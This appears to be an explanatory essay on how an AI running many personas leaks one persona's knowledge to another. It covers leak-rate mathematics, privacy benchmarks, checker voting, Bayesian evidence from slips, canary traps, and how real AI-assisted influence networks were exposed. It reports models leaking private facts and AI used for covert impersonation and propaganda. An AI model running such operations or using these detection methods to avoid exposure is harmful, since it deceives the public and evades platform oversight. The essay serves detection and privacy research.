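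Some foreign facts are also riskier than others. Gupta and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent everyone's information and counted how many facts it wrongly used in at least one of three runs. It used 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, 35.7% of the private details attached to something the task needed, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. At these rates, one tempting fact adds about as much risk as 200 irrelevant ones. When someone asks Ada about the theft, Ben's sighting is a tempting fact, while his shoe size is an irrelevant one.

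### When is an error certain?

If the leak rate is below 100%, a leak can become likely in a game that ends, as with the 91% chance here, but it can't become certain. If the game never ended and p stayed the same, (1 − p)ⁿ would shrink towards zero, and the chance of at least one leak would approach 1.

The leak rate might also change as the operator learns from its mistakes. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas cover this case. Let pₙ be the chance of a leak at the nth opportunity. If the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many leaks ever happen, even if the leaks depend on one another. If the sum is infinite and the opportunities are independent, then with probability 1 leaks keep happening forever.

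Suppose an operator improves so quickly that pₙ = 1/(n + 1)². The chance of a leak is 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. The chance of getting through the first n opportunities without a leak is:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

As n grows, this approaches one half. The operator has an even chance of never making a mistake, however long it runs, and the expected total is about 0.64 leaks.

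An operator that improves more slowly can still be certain to leak eventually. If pₙ = 1/(n + 1), the leak rate still falls towards zero, but the chance of getting through n opportunities without a leak is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1), which equals 1/(n + 1) and also falls towards zero.

The second lemma requires leaks in different messages to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the code that builds Ada's input is correct. If it is correct, Ada never leaks, and if it is wrong, she leaks in 1% of messages. Before anyone knows whether the code is correct, each message has a 0.5% chance of a leak, and over endlessly many messages these chances add up to infinity. But the chance that Ada ever leaks is at most 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the code is correct.

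The mathematician Paul Lévy extended this result to dependent events. His version replaces pₙ with the chance of a leak at the nth opportunity given everything that happened before it, including whether the code is right. With probability 1, leaks continue forever if these chances have an infinite sum, and stop if the sum is finite. So a leak is certain in the long run if every opportunity has at least some fixed chance of a leak, no matter what came before.

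Even a leak that is certain in the long run can take a very long time to become likely. If p were one in a trillion and messages continued at the dating network's pace, it would take about 11,000 years to reach a 50% chance of at least one leak. For any real operator, p and the number of opportunities for a leak matter more than what would happen after infinitely many opportunities.

### Measuring how errors accumulate

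*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of accumulation in assistants that remember a user's past. The study used ten invented users with about 147 facts each, covering subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. Models had to write messages on a user's behalf to people such as doctors, landlords and loan officers, with all the user's facts in the input. Each recipient needed some facts and should not have received others. In one message to a landlord about lease terms, a model mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

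The test measures the share of facts that a model ever revealed to someone who should not have them. For GPT-5, this share rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 wrote five versions of every message, it revealed 25.1% of the facts in at least one version.

If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each version, and the versions were independent, about 40% would have leaked at least once in five versions. The measured figure is lower, most likely because some facts are much more prone to leak than others and leaked repeatedly. But it is far above 9.6%, so many facts that stayed hidden in one version leaked in another. The growth over tasks doesn't fit a constant rate either. A 0.1% chance per task would give only about 4% after 40 tasks, so the first task was probably safer than most.

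When Mireshghallah and colleagues also added forbidden facts to the memory while keeping the number of needed facts the same, GPT-5's violations rose steadily. This supports counting the foreign facts in view.

Some models leaked less only because they shared less information overall. With five versions of each message, GPT-4o revealed 14.8% of the facts it should have withheld, the lowest figure among eight models, but it included only 44% of the facts that the recipients needed. Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1% and included 58% of the needed facts. Prompts that stressed privacy reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it omit more of the facts it should have included.

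### Newer models and better training

Training can slow the accumulation. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method in which a model first writes out why each fact should or should not reach a given recipient. Training then pulls the model towards two versions of itself, one given the reasons for sharing and the other given the reasons for withholding. After 48 tasks from the same test, with five versions of each message, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had revealed about 26% of the forbidden facts without this training. The figure was about 21% with an earlier training method and below 5% with the new one.

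That large improvement only partly carried over to PrivacyLens, which tests models that use tools on a user's behalf. There, the trained model still leaked sensitive information in 47% of cases, down from 57% before training.

More capable models have not removed the problem. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on their workplace scenarios. When one agent had everyone's information, Astra used 19.3% of the facts it should have left out and Fable used 40.3%, counting any fact used in at least one of three runs. When each user had a separate agent and the agents could contact one another directly, both figures fell to between 11% and 12%. This fits the idea that agents leak less when they see fewer facts that belong to others. However, the agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed, with Astra's share falling from 91% to 69% and Fable's from 99% to 68%.

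These percentages can't be compared with GPT-5's because the tasks are different. Each scenario is also a single task, so the test can't show how leaks build up from one task to the next.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with one user's memories presented in different ways. When the memories were in a plain list, memories from one part of the user's life wrongly affected answers about another in 56.2% of cases on average. Grouping them under headings such as "health" and "family" lowered this by 8.8 percentage points. Supplying only memories that closely matched the question lowered it to 24.4%, but the share of cases in which a model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. Omissions accumulate in the same way as leaks, so filtering Ada's memory this strictly would make her less likely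 to repeat Ben's sighting but far more likely to forget the constable's visit.

### One user's secrets and many personas' knowledge

The secrets in *CIMemories* all belong to one user, and the assistant is entitled to know them all. It makes a mistake only when it tells one to the wrong recipient. Ada, by contrast, should not know Ben's fact at all, so it must not affect whom she suspects or where she goes, whoever is listening. *CIMemories* also counts a fact as revealed only if the message states its whole value. A similar count in the mystery game would miss a hint, a pointed question or a search of Cleo's room.

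In another respect, the game's operator has an easier job. The assistant has to keep a user's blood pressure in its memory, because the next message may be to the doctor. But a program can leave Ben's sighting out of Ada's input until he tells her about it, because it isn't needed there before then.

No published experiment seems to count leaks in the replies of thousands of personas. Gupta and colleagues used small teams of coworkers. Liu's test of audience rules was much larger, but it checked only which facts entered the inputs, not what a model then wrote. Anthropic's report on the dating network covers thousands of personas but gives no count of leaks.

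An experiment could separate the possible causes by adding personas while holding the number of foreign facts in view constant, then adding foreign facts while holding the number of personas constant. If only the second change increased leaks, having many personas would not be a risk in itself.

### Does the error rate stay the same?

The simple formula also assumes that p is constant over time, which is hard to check, as a debate about AI agents shows. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined data from the research organization METR on how often agents completed tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they took people. A constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve.

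On this account an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks that take under a minute, or about one-seventieth of an hour. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many steps, and that failing any one of them can ruin the task, but cautioned that the pattern might not hold for other sets of tasks.

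Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that used a more flexible curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the timescale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. If an agent completes a task half the time, it would complete one ten times as long in 0.1% of attempts under a constant failure rate, and in about 6% if k is 0.6. S(t) still approaches zero for any positive k, so a failure rate that falls in this way only delays failure.

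A falling curve may not mean that any agent becomes more reliable during a task. Suppose half of 1,000 personas have badly built inputs and a 10% chance of leaking each day, while the other half have a 0.1% chance. About 5% of all the personas leak on the first day. After 30 days, most of the first group have leaked at least once. Among the personas that have not, only about 0.5% will leak the next day, a tenfold drop even though each persona's chance of leaking has stayed the same.

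Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the same effect could produce the curves in METR's data. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, a declining curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs. If success depended only on the task, an agent that succeeded once would always succeed on that task again. How often two runs of the same task both succeed shows how much the tasks differ, which makes it possible to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task.

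This analysis found no evidence of a declining rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the rate appeared not to be falling and may have been rising. In the later data, the result depended on how the researchers obtained the human times. These findings all require assumptions that the data can't test, including that a longer task behaves like a shorter one that continues.

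Failing at a programming task is also different from leaking a secret. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is closer to the persona problem because it tested agents that build up memories over time. These agents broke rules about the use of information more often than agents without memory did, and their violation rate rose with longer exposure. In office assistants, material from one context contaminated another and caused the violations. If persona memories behave the same way, p rises during a game, and a test of Ada's first 50 messages would underestimate how likely she is to leak in her thousandth. The paper also found that a small monitoring program could predict most violations from what the memory search had retrieved, before the model wrote anything.

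### How long can people keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used similar arithmetic to estimate how long groups of people can keep a secret. If N people know it and each has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance that it has come out after t years is:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that had become public: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a group that wanted at most a 5% chance of exposure over ten years could have no more than 1,257 members.

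An obvious weakness of the estimate is that Grimes could study only secrets that had come out. Skepchick's blog post *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the ones you notice. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought other choices more than made up for it, such as counting all 30,000 of the agency's employees as knowing about the surveillance.

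The equations had problems too. When Grimes applied the formula to 5,000 people who gradually die, the chance of exposure peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell. But the chance that a secret has ever come out can't fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. In both versions φ can't be more than 1, so the expected rate never exceeds one exposure a year, even if a million people know the secret.

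One reader, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) on the original paper, called Grimes's input values for the model completely unsupportable. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, argues that the study has several serious flaws and gives no substantial reason to dismiss even fairly large conspiracy theories.

The figure of four in a million is therefore weak evidence about people, and it can't be applied to personas. Grimes's conspirators can each decide to talk, so treating them as separate risks makes some sense. An operator's personas all depend on the same programs, so one faulty update could make them all leak at once. The toupee problem still applies to personas, because anyone who estimated a leak rate only from operations that gave themselves away would probably get too high a figure.

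### Can checking remove the remaining errors?

An operator can have other models read each draft before sending it. Suppose three checkers each miss 1% of leaks, and a draft goes out if at least two of them approve it. If their misses are independent, the chance that a leak gets through is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, about a thirtieth of what a single checker would miss. If a tenth of each checker's misses are shared, perhaps because the checkers are the same model or rely on the same faulty record, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. Their remaining independent misses add about 0.02%, so the total is about 0.12%, four times as high.

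More checkers would help with only part of this. Five independent checkers voting by majority would miss about 0.001% of leaks, but with the misses that all checkers share, no number of checkers could bring the rate below 0.1%.

If one draft in a thousand contained a leak and the three checkers were independent, the dating network would have about a 50% chance of sending at least one leak in its 2.36 million messages. With the shared misses, the chance would be about 95%.

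Blocking a draft when even one of the three checkers objects would catch more leaks, but it would also block more good drafts. If each checker independently objects to 1% of good drafts, requiring a majority would block 0.03% of them, while the stricter rule would block about 3%. Over 2.36 million messages, the stricter rule would block about 70,000 good drafts, which the personas would have to replace with less informative ones.

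A miss rate of 1% may also be optimistic. Gupta and colleagues used two models to judge whether a text revealed a given fact or reached the right decision. They chose the pair partly for how well it agreed with people. The models' combined verdicts matched the majority verdict of human judges in 88.7% of cases.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked on a very large scale where every step has a right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per thousand moves, a model working alone would make more than a thousand mistakes on average.

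Their system asked for each move in a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The input contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so nothing from earlier calls could distract it. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If r is the chance that a single answer is right, and all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the right answer wins by a margin of k votes is:

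rᵏ / (rᵏ + (1 − r)ᵏ)

With r = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance that a given move is wrong is about one in a billion, and the chance of at least one wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The necessary margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Some errors were shared here too. Across the million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. An early test on 10,000 moves had suggested that errors were independent, because the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning.

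Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Zhang found that many open-weight models usually repeat a secret when it is in their input. Suppose a model keeps Ben's fact out of Ada's reply only 30% of the time. With a margin of three votes, the formula gives a 7% chance that the clean reply wins, so voting would raise the chance of a leak from 70% to 93%.

The puzzle's rules also determine which move is right, and two correct answers are identical, so a program can count votes by checking for exact matches. But two good replies from Ada may have no sentence in common. To count them as votes for the same thing, the operator would need another model to judge whether they reveal the same knowledge, and that model also makes mistakes.

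Some questions about personas do resemble moves in the puzzle. The game's records show whether Ada was in the kitchen when Ben spoke, and whether the constable's remark is in her input. An operator could answer these questions with a simple program, or with several votes if it had only a transcript. Nothing comparable settles whether Ada would begin to suspect Cleo after hearing the hour and noticing that Ben was nervous. If three models that have read the solution all agree that she would, it may be only because the solution names Cleo as the culprit.

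## Who can notice an error, and what does it show?

A model that checks Ada's drafts can consult the game's records, but the people she talks to can't. If she mentions Ben's sighting too early, only someone who knows that he hasn't told her about it yet will notice the error.

### Three audiences

Strangers who each talk to one persona are in the worst position to notice an error. A player who has met only Ada doesn't know whom else she has talked to, so almost anything she says could be something she heard from someone else. The exception is a fact about himself. For example, if a man on a dating app tells one match about his divorce and a different match brings it up, he knows he never told her.

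He can notice omissions more easily, because he knows what he has told each persona. If Ada asks his name for the third time, he can see for himself that she has forgotten it. But people forget names too, so he learns little from this about who is behind her.

Strangers also tend to assume that someone else has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of an Iranian operation that had placed articles in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, one article reached the Port St. Joe Star through PeaceVoice, and the publisher did not verify who the writer was because the newspaper had worked with PeaceVoice for years.

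A community that meets several personas can compare them. Suppose Ben tells the player on Monday that he hasn't spoken to anyone since the theft, and Ada then repeats what Ben saw. Either Ben is lying or the AI has leaked his knowledge to Ada. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* reports that Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists and later removed their pages. The publication could have compared the journalists too, but articles about foreign affairs contain little that one writer could have learned only from another. A community also has more ways for facts to spread. If Ada and Ben have the same cook, Ada may be repeating the cook's gossip.

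A social media platform can see many accounts at once, along with when they post and where they connect from. An AI provider can see what goes into the model, including whether Ben's sighting was in Ada's input. Anthropic says it may see an influence operation while people are still building it, whereas a social media site usually sees one only when its content is already circulating. But Anthropic loses sight of the operation once it goes live, and its investigators then depend on public sources and other companies' data. A provider also has to work out what each persona was entitled to know, which may not be in the input.

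### How much does one slip prove?

Suppose someone does notice that one account knows something only another account should know. Bayes' rule shows how far this should change their mind about whether the two have the same operator:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(slip | same operator) / P(slip | separate people)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds that one operator runs both accounts start at 1 to 10,000. Each conversation has a 5% chance of such a slip if one operator runs both accounts, and a 0.1% chance if separate people do. The likelihood ratio is then 50.

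One slip raises the odds to 1 to 200, so it is still much more likely that the accounts belong to separate people. A second slip raises the odds to 1 to 4, and a third to 12.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. About two of every 27 pairs of accounts with evidence this strong would still be unrelated.

The starting odds are low because 4,700 accounts form about 11 million pairs. If all the accounts were unrelated and each pair had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a coincidental slip, about 11,000 pairs would produce one. A platform therefore sees more real slips than a stranger does, but also far more false ones.

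Each conversation without a slip also counts as evidence, and multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951. After three slips and 50 conversations without one, the odds are only about even. An investigator who counts only the slips will be much too confident.

In the mystery game, the player already knows that one program plays every character, so he learns from a leak only that the program failed to keep the characters' knowledge separate.

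### Newspapers, friends and common causes

The factor of 50 depends on separate people rarely having the same information. Suppose both accounts could have got the fact from a local newspaper, which gives the second account a 2.5% chance of having it whoever runs the accounts. The chance of an apparent slip becomes about 7.4% with one operator and 2.6% with separate people, so the ratio falls from 50 to about 2.8. A mutual friend who might pass on the fact would also lower the ratio.

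The calculation also treats slips as independent, but like other leaks they can come in bursts. Ada may mention Ben's walk, his dinner and his quarrel with the postman because a faulty summary gave her his whole evening, or because a friend told her about it. Once she has mentioned the first detail, both explanations predict the others, so the later details add little evidence. If each later detail then has an 80% chance of coming up with one operator and a 40% chance with separate people, its likelihood ratio is only 2.

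| Number of slips | Independent slips | Both may have read the newspaper | All from one evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| One | 1 to 200 | 1 to 3,500 | 1 to 200 |
| Two | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1,240 | 1 to 100 |
| Three | 12.5 to 1 | 1 to 440 | 1 to 50 |

Investigators have the same difficulty with other kinds of evidence. OpenAI reported that an X account from an operation that posted about technology and tariffs had shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also used. OpenAI judged this overlap too weak to establish a connection, although it added to the impression of one. Anybody can repost an image, so two accounts that share one may have nothing else in common.

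### Planting a fact and seeing where it turns up

An investigator can get a much larger ratio with a planted-fact test, which involves inventing a unique detail, telling it to one identity and checking whether it turns up in another. For example, the player might tell only Ben that he once kept a heron called Gladstone, then wait to see whether Ada mentions it.

Suppose an operator with both accounts would let the detail slip 20% of the time. If an unrelated person had a one in a thousand chance of mentioning it, hearing it from Ada would multiply the odds that the accounts share an operator by 200. If that chance were one in a million, the odds would be multiplied by 200,000, so odds that started at 1 to 10,000 would become 20 to 1. A single detail that almost nobody could guess is therefore better evidence than three ordinary slips. If Ada never mentions the heron, the odds fall by only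 a fifth, because even a shared operator would not mention it 80% of the time.

In spy fiction, a version of this is called a canary trap. Someone gives each suspect a slightly different copy of a document and waits to see which one leaks. In 2019 Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, described using a similar trap to find out who was passing her private Instagram posts to a newspaper. She posted invented stories that only one account could see, and the newspaper printed them. The account's owner sued for libel and lost in 2022. The judge thought it likely that the owner's agent had contacted the newspaper, with the owner's knowledge. The trap had identified the account, but it took a trial to determine who was probably responsible for the leak.

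When there are many suspects, they don't each need a separate fact. Thirteen facts with two versions each give 8,192 combinations, enough to give each of 4,700 personas a different one. But a combination can identify the wrong persona if information from several personas gets mixed. Suppose there are two facts, each with versions 0 and 1. Ada has 00, Ben has 11 and Cleo has 01. A message that combines Ada's version of the first fact with Ben's version of the second has Cleo's combination, 01, so she is wrongly blamed.

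Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor dealt with this problem for pay television in *Tracing Traitors* (1994). Each subscriber's decoder contains a personal set of keys, chosen so that different sets overlap only a little. If k dishonest subscribers pool their keys to build an illegal decoder, at least one of them must have supplied 1/k or more of the keys in it. In the simplest version of the scheme, an innocent subscriber's set matches only about 1/(2k²) of those keys on average. With three dishonest subscribers, these fractions are a third and an eighteenth, so with enough keys the broadcaster can identify a guilty subscriber with very little risk of accusing an innocent one.

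A game's developer can test for leaks in the same way, by putting a different invented detail in each persona's record and searching the replies for details from another persona's record. This catches a persona that repeats such a detail, like the heron, but misses a leak that shows only in what a persona does, such as Ada searching Cleo's room because of what Ben saw.

### Why one transcript is not enough

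To show that Ben's sighting influenced Ada's search, someone has to know what she would have done without it. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider explained the general reason in *Hyperproperties* (2010). Many requirements on a program apply to each run separately. For example, if the requirement is that Ada never says "heron", a single transcript containing the word proves that the program has broken it. Noninterference, the requirement that Ben's information make no difference to Ada, depends on how runs compare with each other. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

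A single transcript of Ada searching Cleo's room can't prove a violation of noninterference, because she might have searched it anyway. If nothing in the program is random, a second run can provide the proof. The developer replays the game with only Ben's sighting changed, so that he saw the gardener, and Ada goes to the potting shed instead. Zhang's twin scenes are the same kind of comparison. If Ada does the same thing in both runs, the program may still be unsafe, because some other change to Ben's notes might affect her.

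A language model's output usually varies by chance between runs, so the developer has to compare how often Ada acts a certain way in each version. If she searches Cleo's room in 60% of runs when Cleo is guilty and 40% when the gardener is, the developer needs roughly 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The player sees only one run and can't go back and change what Ben saw, so he can only judge how likely Ada was to say the same thing anyway. A planted fact partly makes up for this, because he can be fairly sure that Ada would never have mentioned a heron called Gladstone without it.

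### How real networks came to light

None of the published accounts described here mentions a persona that knew something only another persona had been told. If such slips were a practical way to expose persona networks, some of the networks exposed so far should have been discovered that way.

In 2020 The Daily Beast exposed at least 19 invented journalists and consultants who had placed opinion pieces favourable to certain Gulf states in dozens of publications. The Verge quotes the traits the investigation found they shared, most of which an outsider could see. The personas generally wrote for two linked websites, had Twitter accounts created in March or April 2020, used fake or stolen photographs, and promoted one another's work. They had also lied about their qualifications, which someone could check with the institutions they named.

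The Iranian operation of October 2026 had a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines". One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran, and X's showed that his account there connected through an Android app from West Asia. Any reader could have looked this up without knowing anything about the other six journalists.

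In the Russian case that OpenAI disclosed the same day, which it calls "Dark Clark", the operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports were not entirely reliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes how the operators asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in.

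Matching text can link an AI provider's records to posts on a social media platform. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts, each from a different X account, that match a batch of comments one ChatGPT account had generated. Someone who saw only one of those posts would have had no reason to connect it with the other five.

Anthropic's influence cases from 2026 fit the same pattern. The largest set of outlets was a network of about 70 invented news websites, which Anthropic traced to an advertising agency in France. On September 11, 2025, the websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. They also all ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment. This is much stronger evidence that they weren't separate newsrooms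 than the matching articles are, since independent newspapers often carry the same agency story. More than 250 commenting accounts supported the network, most of them created in June and July 2025.

In three Iranian cases, the people using Claude repeatedly named their own institutions, locations and roles in their conversations with it. Documents with official branding and public information about the individuals supported these statements. The operators made this slip themselves, and only the provider could see it. Other cases began with outside tips. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, alerted Anthropic to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about one in Kenya.

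A knowledge error would have been easiest to notice in a case of impersonation. An operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian opposition group copied a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to imitate his writing, then held live political conversations with people he knew. They could have noticed if "he" had forgotten a private conversation with them. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realize the account was AI-assisted. Anthropic did not report whether "he" ever seemed to have forgotten anything.

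Whether an error is noticed can depend on who sees it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had ever heard of it. Any of the three could have spotted the falsehood at once, while an ordinary visitor would have seen a list of respectable names. The error was a false claim about real people, though, and did not involve one persona revealing another's information.

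There are two reasons not to conclude that knowledge slips are rare or harmless. Most of these personas published articles or comments and held few private conversations, so people had little chance to confide anything that could leak. Most of the reports also come from companies that can see account data, connection records and repeated text, so they would be expected to find mainly those kinds of evidence. A user who caught a dating match repeating something he had told a different match might have closed the app without reporting it.

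Even when a recipient becomes suspicious, the reason may have nothing to do with what the persona knows. Tom's Hardware describes an email from a supposed reporter that contained loaded questions and offered only a written interview. The recipient forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI safety nonprofit The Midas Project. Johnston ran it through an AI-text detector, then investigated the website behind the email and found that the reporter was not a real person. The detector could indicate that an AI had probably written the email, but not who was running that AI or what other information it had been given.

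### Software that looks for linked accounts

Research on linked accounts also began with behaviour and text. In *An Army of Me* (2017), Srijan Kumar and colleagues studied sockpuppets, meaning several accounts run by one person, in nine online discussion communities. They identified 3,656 sockpuppets, mainly by finding accounts that repeatedly posted in the same discussions from the same internet address within 15 minutes of each other. Pairs of sockpuppets were more likely than ordinary pairs of users to take part in the same discussion at the same time.

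A program trained on such features scored 0.68 at telling a single sockpuppet from an ordinary user, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 at recognizing a pair of accounts run by the same person. Two accounts together were much easier to spot than one alone, and a community or platform has an advantage over a stranger because it can see accounts together. But Kumar and colleagues could label only the sockpuppets that shared an address, so the scores may not hold for people who ran their accounts from different places.

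A detector with a good score can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags if linked pairs are rare. One that catches 90% of linked pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the odds that a pair is linked start at 1 to 10,000, a flag raises them only to about 1 to 111.

More recently, Luca Luceri and colleagues applied the idea to videos about the 2024 American presidential election. Their paper, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), looked for coordinated accounts using signs such as synchronized posting and reused content. Language models can also compare what people write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues had models extract identifying details from anonymous profiles, search for similar profiles elsewhere and then reason about the best candidates. In the most favourable setting,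 90% of the proposed matches were correct and the method found 68% of the true matches, compared with almost none for the best method without a language model.

That method works because a real person has one life, and details of it turn up in everything they write. Ada and Ben have different invented lives, so if the AI keeps them separate, the method should have less to match. Similar prose is also weak evidence, since unrelated people who use the same chatbot may sound alike. But if a detail from one persona's life leaks into another's conversation, a model that reads both conversations might detect it when no single listener could. Nobody seems to have measured how often a model would catch such leaks, or how many pairs of real friends it would wrongly flag.
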